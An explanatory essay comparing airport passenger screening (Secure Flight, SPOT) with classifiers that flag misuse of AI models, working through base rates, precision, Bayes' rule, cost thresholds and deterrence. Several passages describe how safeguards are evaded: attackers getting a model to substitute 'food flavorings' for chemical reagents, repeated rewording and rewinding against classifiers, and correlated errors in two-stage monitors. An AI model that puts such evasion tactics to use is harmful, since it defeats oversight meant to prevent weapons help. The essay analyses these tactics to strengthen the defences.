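# Base rates, false positives and accountability in classifiers that flag AI misuse

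## Airport screening and AI misuse classifiers compared

A misuse classifier is an automated system that scores requests to an AI model, or the model's answers, for signs of dangerous use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both run such classifiers on their services. The people they most want to stop, such as someone seeking help with a biological weapon, are rare among the very large number who are fixing software or asking about a blood test. When a score is high enough, the system flags the request for action, which can range from an answer by a weaker model to a report to the police.

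US airports have had a similar problem for decades. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress set up after the attacks of September 2001, has to find a handful of dangerous people among hundreds of millions of passengers a year. It has used prescreening to assess passengers' records before the flight and behavioural screening to assess their conduct at the checkpoint. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has examined the results at length, so airport screening offers a better-documented comparison for AI misuse classifiers, which are newer.

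### Prescreening

Sorting passengers by what is known about them predates TSA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening*, a 2014 briefing for Congress, the Federal Aviation Administration used rudimentary profiles in the early 1970s to decide which passengers to screen and whose bags to search. Screening became universal in 1973 and the profiles largely fell out of use, but the agency kept checking airline booking records for signs of a raised threat. "No-fly" lists of known or suspected terrorists also existed before 2001, but they were limited and proved ineffective.

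The present system is Secure Flight. It had predecessors that never went into service because of worries about data mining and privacy, and in 2008 the head of TSA called for a new process to begin the following year. According to Explore's *The Unexpected TSA Check*, the airline sends each passenger's details to TSA 72 hours before departure, and TSA sends back a result. Afar's *Got SSSS on Your Boarding Pass?*, citing a TSA spokesman, reports that before TSA replies, the system compares the passenger's full name, date of birth and sex with government watch lists and lists of trusted travellers.

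Most people then go through ordinary screening. A "selectee" gets a boarding pass marked SSSS and a more thorough search, and a person on the no-fly list does not board. Members of PreCheck, TSA's trusted-traveller programme, go through a quicker line. TSA uses these broad categories rather than fine-grained scores. The Congressional Research Service noted that scoring individual passengers had seemed too complex and controversial to become a central part of TSA's strategy. TSA does not publish its exact selection criteria, and The Points Guy, a travel site, says selection is partly random, so a passenger who finds SSSS on a boarding pass cannot work out why.

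### The three steps of SPOT

Behavioural screening needed no records. In October 2003 TSA began testing Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), in which specially trained officers looked for signs of stress, fear or deception. The stated aim was to find people with "mal-intent". By fiscal year 2012 TSA had about 3,000 of these officers at 176 of the more than 450 airports it regulates, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013).

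First, two officers watched the queue, moving about and talking briefly with passengers. Their 2011 instructions listed 94 signs, each worth a set number of points, and the officers had to judge what they saw against what was normal for that airport at that time. TSA estimated that an officer needed less than 30 seconds to observe an average passenger. Anyone whose points reached a threshold went on to the next step, along with any travelling companions, however the companions had behaved.

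A threshold is the score a case must reach, or in some systems exceed, to be flagged. TSA treats the signs it looks for as sensitive, and GAO left them out of its public report, so this example is invented. Suppose sweating counted for one point, avoiding an officer's eyes for two, and the threshold were four. A passenger who did both would score three and not be flagged, but one who also fidgeted, for one more point, would be.

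Referral screening came next and took 13 minutes on average. The passenger underwent a pat-down and a search of personal property while the officers checked travel documents and made what the procedures called casual conversation. The conversation was formally voluntary and was meant to confirm or dispel the suspicion by finding out why the passenger had behaved oddly. Officers added points for any new signs to the first score, and if the total stayed below a second threshold, the passenger was free to go to the gate.

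If the total passed that second threshold, the officers called the police. They also had to call, whatever the passenger's score, if they found a forged document, a weapon or a suspected illegal item, or if the passenger made a remark about explosives or refused to complete the screening after it had begun. The police could decline to come. A police officer who came heard the reason for concern and could then let the passenger go without questioning, ask questions, run a criminal background check, or detain or arrest the passenger. Whether or not the police came, TSA's security director for the airport, or a deputy, decided whether the passenger could continue to the gates.

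TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT by the end of fiscal year 2012. In 2013, GAO concluded that the available evidence did not support using behavioral signs to identify threats. TSA later shortened its list of signs. According to the trade publication HSToday, the agency began training screeners in August 2017 on a revised set of 36 indicators under the name Optimized Behavior Detection.

### From a classifier's score to a police report

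In the AI case, software does the first screening. The classifiers described in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) are versions of Claude that the company has instructed or specially trained to detect particular kinds of violation. Several can run at once while the conversation continues. They have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that language models work with), so checking everything thoroughly would be expensive.

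One way to reduce the compute needed for screening is much like SPOT. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design in which a first check, which takes very little compute, screens every exchange. It uses the main model's internal activations, numbers that the model already computes when producing an answer. Suspicious exchanges go on to a slower, more accurate stage that considers the question and the answer together. The first check can be wrong fairly often without affecting the user, because a flag only leads to a second check by software, whereas under SPOT it led to a search.

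When the system flags a possible misuse, the mildest response is to steer the model. Anthropic can add instructions mid-conversation, for instance when a user seems to be trying to generate spam. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer altogether, which amounts to a refusal.

AI developers can now send a flagged request to a less capable model, a fallback between an ordinary answer and a refusal. Anthropic adopted this approach for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. When the classifiers flagged a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was notified of the switch. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company also used a fallback for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, sending suspicious traffic to the weaker GPT-5.2. For some later cybersecurity models, OpenAI may temporarily limit access while it reviews the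 suspicious activity.

The case for a fallback is based on dual-use requests, whose answers could serve legitimate work or an attack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist or a poisoner could ask how to do this in much the same words. Refusing would turn the pharmacologist away, but a full answer might help the poisoner, so the company gives both a weaker answer.

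Professionals who find this too restrictive can apply for vetting. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weak points, among the tasks that still go to another model. It also describes programmes that give approved security and life-science workers looser limits. The newest release continues this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

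Human reviewers get involved when a company looks beyond a single request to the whole account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process for violence and similar harms. Trained reviewers assess a flagged conversation alongside earlier messages and the user's behavior over time, because an automated system may pick up a worrying signal without capturing what the user meant. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review, or find a violation. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the same person's other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Lesser penalties include warnings and limits on access. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* explains how users can appeal.

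Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. That figure covers every kind of violation, including breaches of the company's rules on which regions it serves, so it is not even a rough count of dangerous users.

Most enforcement involves only the company and the user, and reporting to the police is the last step. OpenAI sends a limited subset of cases for more thorough investigation and notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It says it keeps the criteria flexible because a person planning violence may never mention the target, the means and the time to a chatbot.

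### The two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless case that the system flags. For example, a patient who asks Fable 5 to explain a lab result might get the weaker model's explanation because the question sounded like biology research. A false negative is a dangerous case that the system fails to flag. In Anthropic's tests, attackers got a model to write "food flavorings" in place of chemical reagents, so that the answer looked innocent on its own. Such an answer is a false negative if the classifier doesn't flag it.

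Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more dangerous requests but also flags more harmless ones. Anthropic illustrates this with a line of requests running from clearly benign to clearly harmful, divided by a boundary. At Fable 5's launch, the company set the boundary far toward the benign side, leaving a safety margin of requests that triggered the classifier even though they were very likely harmless.

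Moving a classifier's boundary can reduce false positives, but on its own it also lets more threats through. A company can also reduce them by making the classifier better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Anthropic presents its August 2026 update as an improvement of this second kind, in which it rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it, and then moved the boundary. The difference matters because a company's announcement that false positives have fallen does not show whether false negatives have risen.

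### Where the cases are alike and where they differ

| | Airports | AI services | Alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the threat | Very few attackers among hundreds of millions of passengers | Very few would-be mass attackers among a vast number of users | Yes |
| Rules | TSA withholds its signs and selection criteria | Companies name the subjects covered but keep many details private | Yes |
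| Cost of a miss | Possibly an attack on an aircraft | Possibly help with a weapon or a major cyberattack | Yes |
| Lighter checks after vetting | PreCheck | Trusted-access programmes | Yes |
| What the screener judges | Records or, under SPOT, demeanour | The request and the answer | No |
| Cost of another attempt | A new trip through the checkpoint, with a risk of arrest | Often no more than rewording the request | No |
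| Usual result of a flag | A search | A weaker answer or a refusal | No |

Nobody knows the true number of threats in either airport screening or AI use. According to GAO, about 1.3 billion people passed through the checkpoints at SPOT airports in fiscal years 2011 and 2012. The number who meant to attack an aircraft must have been tiny. For AI, the number of threats depends on what counts as one. Spam and petty fraud are presumably far more common than attempts to build a weapon, and a company may have classifiers for all of them. So the base rate, the share of all screened cases that are real threats, can differ greatly between classifiers at the same company.

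The reason for keeping detection criteria secret is similar for airport screening and AI misuse classifiers. Raphael Ron, an Israeli aviation security expert quoted by the Congressional Research Service, complained that terrorists like detection equipment because they can count on it to do only what it did before. An exact list of suspicious signs, or of the phrases that trigger a classifier, would be at least as useful to people trying to avoid detection.

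The largest difference is probably what the screener judges. A SPOT officer had to infer a state of mind from a passenger's behaviour, and then a plan from that state of mind, though fear of flying could explain the behaviour just as well. A classifier evaluates the request itself, and a request for help with a nerve agent is already part of the harmful act. But the text often doesn't show who typed it or why. Anthropic points out that the same query can be beneficial from a security professional and dangerous from someone else, so screening dual-use requests still involves guessing at intent, from words instead of demeanour.

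Repeated attempts are a problem mainly for the AI companies, because airport passengers can't try a checkpoint hundreds of times. In one of its internal tests of Fable 5, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and let it restart or rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. When it launched Fable 5, the company decided to keep all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. With Fable 5.1, it began to let eligible business customers use the model with no retention. Bans make another attempt harder, but they don't stop everyone. Anthropic has mentioned operations that use thousands of fake accounts to copy a model's abilities.

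A SPOT referral meant 13 minutes of extra screening and a pat-down for the traveler, while a fallback gives the user a somewhat worse answer with a notice attached. A ban is harsher, particularly for someone whose work depends on the account. A report to the police can have the same consequences whether it comes from TSA or OpenAI.

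## Why most flags for rare threats are false

When a threat is rare enough, most of the flags that a screening system raises will be false, even if the system makes very few mistakes. This follows from arithmetic, so it applies to an officer at a checkpoint as much as to software. People on both sides of the argument about screening accept this, but they disagree about how useful a flag is when it is probably false.

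### Counting true and false flags

Suppose a misuse classifier screens 10 million exchanges, each made up of one request and the model's answer, and one exchange in a million is truly dangerous. At that base rate, 10 exchanges are dangerous and 9,999,990 are harmless. The classifier flags 95% of the dangerous exchanges (its detection rate) and 0.05% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). Both rates are good, and the false positive rate is about as low as the refusal rate Anthropic has reported on real traffic for one of its classifier systems.

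This classifier will catch 9 or 10 of the dangerous exchanges. It will also flag 0.05% of the harmless ones, which is about 5,000. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is therefore about 0.2%, or one in 527. A reviewer reading the flagged exchanges would see hundreds of harmless ones for each dangerous one, even though the classifier leaves 99.95% of harmless exchanges unflagged.

If one exchange in 10,000 is dangerous instead, the same classifier catches 950 of the 1,000 dangerous exchanges and still raises about 5,000 false flags, so its precision is about 16%. Nobody knows which of these base rates is closer to the truth for a given kind of misuse, so a company can't calculate its precision from its classifier's error rates alone. Somebody has to judge the flagged exchanges to measure it.

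Precision on a test set can be badly misleading for the same reason. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a program that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of the essays that people wrote. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are right, but if only 1% are, that falls to about 16%. The problem is worse for software that searches the web for text in rare languages. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example in which a program scores 99% on a test set with balanced classes. On the web, it might find 9,900 of the 10,000 documents in some rare language, but a false positive rate of 0.01% across 100 billion documents would also produce 10 million wrong flags.

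### Bayes' rule in odds form

The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds that an exchange is dangerous are the number of dangerous exchanges divided by the number of harmless ones. Write $b$ for the base rate, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false positive rate. Out of $N$ exchanges, the classifier raises $Nbd$ true flags and $N(1-b)f$ false ones. Dividing the first by the second gives

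$$\frac{\text{true flags}}{\text{false flags}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{d}{f}.$$

This is Bayes' rule. The first fraction on the right is the odds of danger before the classifier gives its verdict. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a dangerous exchange than a harmless one. Multiplying them gives the odds of danger after a flag. Precision is those odds divided by one plus the odds.

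In the worked example, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.0005, or 1,900, which means a flag multiplies the odds of danger by that much. This is strong evidence, but the odds start at 1 to 999,999, so a flag raises them only to about 1 to 526. With a base rate of one in 10,000, the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and the same flag raises them to about 1 to 5.

### The likelihood ratio a classifier needs

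Bayes' rule also works backwards, from a wanted precision to the classifier that could deliver it. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, does this for the risk scores that US courts use when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial. For a precision of at least $\alpha$, the likelihood ratio has to satisfy

$$\frac{d}{f} \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{1-b}{b}.$$

At a base rate of 1%, a classifier needs a likelihood ratio of at least 99 for half its flags to be right. In most US jurisdictions, the police arrest between 2% and 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before their trial. At 3%, a tool that predicts these arrests would need a ratio of about 32 to reach the same accuracy, and Pollanen estimates that existing tools have ratios between 2 and 6. If so, a "high risk" label for violence is wrong far more often than right.

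AI misuse can be much rarer than that. The first two rows of the table are Pollanen's, and the other two apply the same formula to the base rates in the worked example.

| Base rate | Ratio needed for 25% precision | For 50% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 171 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 891 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,333 | 9,999 | about 90,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 333,000 | about 1 million | about 9 million |

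The example classifier, with its ratio of 1,900, separates the two groups hundreds of times better than the courtroom tools do. But at a base rate of one in a million, that ratio would have to be about 500 times higher to reach 50% precision. To get there while catching 95% of the dangerous exchanges, the classifier could raise no more than 9 or 10 false flags in 10 million exchanges.

Pollanen proves that recalibrating a classifier's scores, so that 2% of the exchanges scored at 2% are dangerous, cannot improve precision. Recalibration makes the scores more accurate as probabilities but keeps every case in the same order, so the same cases fall above the corresponding threshold as before.

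Raising the threshold, by contrast, changes which cases the classifier flags. Suppose a stricter threshold cut the false flags from 5,000 to 500 and the true ones from 9 or 10 to 6. Precision would rise to 1.2%, about six times what it was, but the classifier would miss 4 of the 10 dangerous exchanges instead of at most one. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a miss causes, which precision does not measure.

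### Why a flag rate is not a false positive rate

A company can easily measure its flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that its classifier flags, correctly or not. The false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that the classifier flags, so measuring it requires knowing which traffic was harmless.

The flag rate sets upper and lower limits on the false positive rate. Let $r$ be the flag rate and $b$ the fraction of exchanges that are dangerous. False flags can't outnumber all flags, so the false positive rate is at most $r/(1-b)$, which for a rare threat is almost exactly $r$. True flags can't outnumber dangerous exchanges, so the false positive rate is at least $(r-b)/(1-b)$. Suppose a company flags 0.05% of its traffic and is confident that no more than one exchange in 10,000 is dangerous. Then its false positive rate must lie between about 0.04% and 0.05%, so the flag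 rate is a good enough estimate of it for practical purposes.

The limits are much less informative for common kinds of abuse. If 1% of traffic is spam and a filter flags 1% of traffic, the filter could be perfect, or it could be flagging only harmless messages and missing all the spam. The flag rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how many flags are false or how much spam gets through.

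A classifier can also flag some users, such as biologists, far more often than its average rate over all traffic suggests. If biology questions made up 1% of traffic and the classifier flagged nothing else, an overall flag rate of 0.05% would mean that it flagged one biology question in 20.

Some people also use "false positive rate" to mean the share of flags that are false, rather than the share of harmless cases that are flagged. In *United States v. Lopez* (1971), a federal court approved in principle of profiling airline passengers to find hijackers, though it overturned the conviction before it. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, testimony to the US Senate, Taipale (2007), the head of a policy research centre, gives that profile a 94% false positive rate because only 6% of the people it selected for searches were armed. In the terms used here, 6% is the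 profile's precision. The share of harmless passengers it picked out must have been far below 94%, or officers would have been searching nearly everyone who flew.

### From intrusion alarms to terrorist data mining

Medicine has the same problem with tests for rare diseases. Axelsson (1999) applied the reasoning to computer security, where programs search a network's logs for signs of a break-in, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagines a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. If there are two attempted intrusions a day and each leaves traces in ten records, the base rate is 2 in 100,000.

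Even a detector that never missed would then need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share of real alarms would fall only to 58%. Raising the false alarm rate does much more damage. At 1 false alarm per 1,000 events, the site would get 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of all alarms would be real. Axelsson admits that the base rate is an assumption, which is a weakness because the required false alarm rate depends directly on it.

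Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the journal version published the following year, also considers the person who has to answer the alarms. No one had run experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people will have lost all trust in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. If so, low precision also damages detection, because a security officer may ignore a correct alarm after fifty false ones.

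After the attacks of September 2001, critics applied this argument to counterterrorism. The US Defense Department was funding research called Total Information Awareness, which they expected to lead to searches of ordinary people's purchases and travel for signs of a plot. In *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2007) assumes a system that wrongly flags one innocent event in 100, and a billion possible plots a year of which one is real. That system would produce 10 million false alarms for each real plot. Another Schneier essay, *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, uses the same error rates but assumes a trillion events and ten real plots, which gives a billion false alarms per plot. Both calculations are correct, and their results differ by a factor of 100 because the assumed base rates do.

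*Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), by Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares searching for terrorists with direct mail. More than 90% of the people a retailer targets as likely customers never buy anything, and hardly anybody minds, because a wasted letter costs about a dollar. The same error rate in a terrorism investigation would put innocent people under surveillance and use up years of investigators' time.

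Their second objection is that terrorist attacks are too few and too varied for an algorithm to learn a pattern from, whereas credit card companies learn what fraud looks like from thousands of cases a year. If they are right, the algorithm will have a poor likelihood ratio in addition to the low base rate. Taipale answers that the steps leading up to an attack, such as identity theft and buying weapons, are common enough to study, and that people who know terrorist methods can act out plots to supply examples. AI companies are in a better position, since their staff can write as many dangerous requests as they like to train a classifier on, though these may not closely resemble what real attackers type.

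Jonas and Harper describe a search that Hank Asher, who owned a data company, ran soon after the September 11 attacks. He searched the company's records for people who seemed to have ties to terrorism, with ethnicity and religion among the main criteria. A list of the 1,200 people he considered most dangerous included five of the hijackers. Jonas and Harper point out that more than 99% of the list was wrong. Even so, with 19 hijackers in a country of nearly 300 million, a person on the list was about 65,000 times as likely to be one of them as a person picked at random. But Asher drew up the list when everyone already knew who the hijackers were and how they had worked, so it is poor evidence that anyone could have drawn it up before the attacks.

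### What the defenders say about false positives

Taipale concedes that a search for rare threats can flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. In the testimony's example, a classifier that is 99.9% accurate searches 300 million people for 3,000 terrorists and flags 2,997 of them, along with 299,997 innocent people. But Taipale argues that it is a mistake to assume that a single classifier makes a single pass and that everyone it flags suffers as a result.

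Three computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts, Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), argued in *Information Awareness* that critics had imagined an unrealistically crude system. A crude system sorts people into two groups, but a real one can rank them, so that investigators start at the top and stop when they run out of time. It can also use links between people. In Taipale's example, two passengers who share a frequent flyer number may be of no interest, but the number deserves a closer look if one of them is a known suspect. Jensen and colleagues simulated a system along these lines and found it much more accurate than the crude version. Their deliberately simple simulation shows what could happen under certain conditions, not how any real programme performed.

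The classifier in the worked example looks more useful when its flags are used to rank exchanges for review. Reviewers will find one dangerous exchange in every 527 flagged ones, compared with one in a million if they read at random. Marketers call this improvement "lift", and Taipale argues that any appreciable lift is worth having when investigators are scarce. The National Research Council's *Data Mining and Information Fusion* (2008) describes a similar division of labour for counterterrorism, in which software ranks the cases and people set the cutoff and check each case before anyone acts on it. The first flag is no more precise under this arrangement, but it leads only to a second look.

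### What a second check can do

How much a second classifier helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a second classifier examines the 5,010 flagged exchanges. In tests on ordinary traffic, it catches 95% of dangerous exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first classifier's, 9 of the dangerous exchanges and 50 of the harmless ones will still be flagged. Precision rises from 0.2% to 15%. The likelihood ratios, 1,900 and 95, multiply to about 180,000. The detection rates multiply too, so the pair catches 90% of the dangerous exchanges instead of 95%.

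But the 5,000 harmless exchanges that reach the second classifier are the ones the first wrongly flagged, so they are not a random sample of harmless traffic. Many could be from toxicologists, novelists and people who have just watched a documentary about nerve gas, and a second classifier that reads the same words may well make the same mistakes. If it wrongly flags 40% of these exchanges, 2,000 false flags remain and precision stays below 0.5%. If it were a copy of the first classifier, all 5,000 false flags would remain.

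The second stage should therefore be judged by its false positive rate on cases the first stage has wrongly flagged, because its rate on ordinary traffic can be much lower. A good way to make the two stages err differently is to give the second one new evidence, such as the rest of the conversation or the account's history. Waiting can also supply new evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive while ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and proposes policies based on waiting times.

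Overlap does less damage to the detection of dangerous exchanges. If both classifiers easily detect the same ones, the pair will miss fewer than multiplying their detection rates suggests. Taipale argues that a system can also recover cases it missed by following links from the true cases it finds. That works for a conspiracy, but a lone user with a new account has few links to follow. Still, if reviewers confirm that one exchange is dangerous, they have good reason to read the account's others.

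Critics of screening have also made the independence mistake. In a letter to Congress about Total Information Awareness, the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, supposed that the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of records. It said that monthly checks on the whole country could then wrongly identify as many as 3 million citizens in a year. Jensen and colleagues noticed that this estimate assumes each month's errors fall mostly on new people. A classifier that checks much the same records every month will mostly flag the same people again, so the true number could be ten times smaller, with about 300,000 people each flagged twelve times.

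### When a mostly false flag is worth acting on

The wasted letter in Jonas and Harper's comparison also illustrates the best reply to the base-rate objection, which is that 0.2% precision may be good enough, depending on what the company does with a flag and what happens if it does nothing.

Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged case is dangerous, $C_{FP}$ the cost of acting on a harmless case, and $C_{FN}$ the cost of leaving a dangerous one alone. Acting risks an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Doing nothing risks $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is the cheaper choice when the second is larger, which rearranges to

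$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

This assumes that correct decisions have no downside and that acting prevents all of the harm. If a fallback would prevent only half of the harm, because the attacker can find some of the same information in a library, $C_{FN}$ should be half as large.

The first case is a fallback, where a mistake gives the user a somewhat worse answer. At a precision of one in 527, fallbacks are worthwhile as long as a miss does more than 526 times as much harm as a mistaken fallback. For help with a biological weapon, the ratio should be far higher, even if very few of the people who ask could ever build one. If it is 100,000, the company should act on any flag with a better than 0.001% chance of being right. The flags in the worked example have about 190 times that chance.

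A mistaken police report can bring officers to an innocent person's door. Suppose this is 50,000 times as bad as a mistaken fallback, and the harm of a miss stays at 100,000. The formula then gives 50,000 divided by 150,000, so a report needs a one in three chance of being right. A precision of 0.2% is far below that, and even the 16% from the higher base rate is only about half of it. These harm values are invented, and different values would give different thresholds. But as long as a mistaken report is much worse than a mistaken fallback, a flag that justifies the fallback can easily fail to justify the report.

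The formula can justify almost any response if a miss is harmful enough. If a miss were 100 million times as harmful as a mistaken fallback, the threshold for a police report would drop to 0.05%, and the company should then report all 5,010 flagged exchanges to catch 9 or 10 real threats. But the fallback has already withheld the answer by the time anyone considers a report, so $C_{FN}$ should include only the additional harm that the report would prevent. A human reviewer could also check the exchanges first, at little cost, which might raise $p$ a great deal. And 5,000 reports would take the police away from other work, so each mistaken report does more harm as the number of reports grows.

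Some people would reject a decision based only on total harms and benefits, even if these were counted correctly. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* points out that Blackstone's maxim, that it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to be convicted, is about how bad one error is relative to the other. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the formula gives a threshold of 91% probability of guilt. The same article cites the legal scholar E. K. Cheng, who argues that courts must also keep the risk of a false conviction acceptably low, whatever the total harms and benefits. A similar rule for police reports would set a minimum precision that applied no matter how large the possible catastrophe.

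The formula also applies to each case separately, while precision is an average across all flagged exchanges. An exchange that barely reaches the classifier's threshold is usually less likely to be dangerous than a typical flagged one. A fallback could therefore be justified for a company's flags on average but not for the lowest-scoring third of them.

### How screening effort should follow risk

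Thorough checks are expensive, so somebody has to decide who gets them. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), William Press of the University of Texas at Austin showed that the best rate of searching rises with the square root of the risk. A passenger who is nine times as likely as another to be a terrorist should therefore be searched three times as often. He also showed that searching that passenger nine times as often is no better than ignoring the risk and searching both equally often.

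The proof is short, and *To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically?*, a blog post about the paper, sets it out. Suppose there is one culprit, who is person $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that each search picks person $i$ with probability $w_i$. If $i$ is the culprit, it takes $1/w_i$ searches on average to find them. Averaged over everyone it might be, the expected number of searches is

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{w_i}.$$

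Picking at random from $N$ people makes every $w_i$ equal to $1/N$, and the sum is $N$. Searching in proportion to risk makes $w_i$ equal to $p_i$, so every term is 1 and the sum is again $N$. The sum is smallest when $w_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$.

For example, if 100 of 1,000 passengers are each nine times as likely as any other passenger to be the culprit, random searches need 1,000 attempts on average to find the culprit, and so do searches in proportion to risk. Searches in proportion to the square root of risk need 800. Searching in proportion to risk does badly because officers keep searching the same 100 people again, and nearly all of them are innocent.

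The result assumes that the checkpoint keeps no record of whom it has already searched. In the example, a screener who could search each person once, from most to least risky, would need only about 300 searches. The result also assumes that a search never misses the culprit. Press extends the rule to searches that can fail, in which case people whom a search is more likely to miss should be searched more often. The first assumption is usually wrong for AI services because reviewers keep records of what they have read, so they have good reason to start with the highest scores and work down. The square-root rule would suit repeated spot checks on accounts better.

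The most important assumption is that the risk estimates are accurate. Nobody has good data on who is likely to be a terrorist, or which users want a weapon, and errors in the estimates send searches to the wrong people. By 2010, Press was recommending plain random selection, partly because it is robust against false assumptions (UT Austin, *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed*). Profiling can also appear to confirm itself. If the police breathalyse people named Patrick more often than others, they will catch more drunk Patricks and may conclude that Patricks need even more attention. AI reviewers who read only flagged exchanges could be misled in the same way, because they will find only the misuse that the classifier already recognises. Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges guards against this and helps reviewers estimate how much misuse the classifier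 misses.

### The appeal to deterrence

Press also defended random searches as a deterrent. The base-rate arithmetic leaves out this benefit because people who stay away are never counted. Suppose an attacker would gain $G$ by succeeding and lose $L$ by being caught, and the chance of being caught is $d$. An attempt is worth making only if $(1-d)G > dL$. Screening can therefore prevent attacks even if every flag it raises is false, as long as attackers believe that $d$ and $L$ are large enough.

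Taipale adds that attackers who try to avoid a screen may give themselves away. When the British set up roadblocks in operations against the IRA, they often watched the side roads to see who turned off. Taipale applies the same idea to a 2003 student paper on how a terrorist group could defeat passenger profiling, arguing that a group that followed the paper's strategy would probably lose some of its members and, through them, the rest. Taipale also argues that screening can be worth doing even if some attackers can evade it, just as locking a door is worthwhile even though burglars can pick locks.

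The inequality is less encouraging for AI misuse. If a flag leads only to a weaker answer, $L$ is close to zero, so trying is worthwhile at any detection rate below 100%, and so is trying again. If a classifier caught each attempt with a probability of 95% and its errors were independent, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of getting at least one past it. Deterrence has to come from action against the account or from the police. An attacker who fears a ban could also take the request to another company's model, which would move the threat without reducing it. Disguising a request in code words might give a classifier something new to detect, as the side roads did for the British, but only if someone has trained it to detect such disguises.

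Deterrence is also hard to prove. The better a screen deters attackers, the lower the base rate falls and the worse its precision gets. A screen that deterred every attacker would have a precision of zero, as would one that no attacker had ever targeted. Telling them apart would require evidence that attempts fell where the screening began and did not rise by as much elsewhere.

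## Laboratory research and red-team tests

In a controlled test, the experimenter knows which cases are dangerous and can therefore measure both the detection rate and the false positive rate. Psychologists have run such tests for decades by asking some people to lie and others to watch them, and the observers are barely better than chance at spotting liars. AI companies do something similar, called red-teaming, when they pay people to attack their models. Anthropic's classifiers have stopped about 95% of the test attacks that would otherwise have worked.

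### How well people detect lies

For its 2013 audit of SPOT, GAO reviewed four meta-analyses that together covered more than 400 separate studies. In three of them, people who judged from behaviour whether someone was lying were right 54% of the time on average. The fourth found no effect that differed significantly from chance.

If observers make the two kinds of error equally often, 54% accuracy means that they flag 54% of liars and 46% of honest people. The likelihood ratio is 0.54 divided by 0.46, or about 1.2. If one passenger in a million is dangerous, a flag from such an observer raises the chance to about 1.2 in a million.

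The assumption matters because average accuracy doesn't determine the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate. If half the people in a test are lying, 54% accuracy means only that the detection rate is 8 percentage points higher than the false positive rate. An observer who accused 10% of the liars and 2% of the honest people would also be right 54% of the time, with a ratio of 5. SPOT officers referred very few passengers, so their ratio could in principle have been higher than 1.2. But a ratio of 5 would still leave the chance at five in a million, and the 54% figure doesn't show that strict observers achieve that ratio.

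Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. One of the 2006 meta-analyses, by Bond and DePaulo, compared people trained in fields such as law enforcement with people who had no such training, and found no difference in their ability. It compared occupations and didn't test TSA's own course, but it gives little reason to expect much from one.

Individual signs are no more reliable. A 2011 meta-analysis found only weak correlations between lying and the behaviours psychologists have studied most, such as fidgeting, shifting posture and avoiding eye contact. According to a 2007 review that GAO also consulted, liars in experiments move their hands, feet and legs less than people telling the truth, contrary to common belief. An officer who added points for restless legs could therefore be more likely to flag honest passengers than liars.

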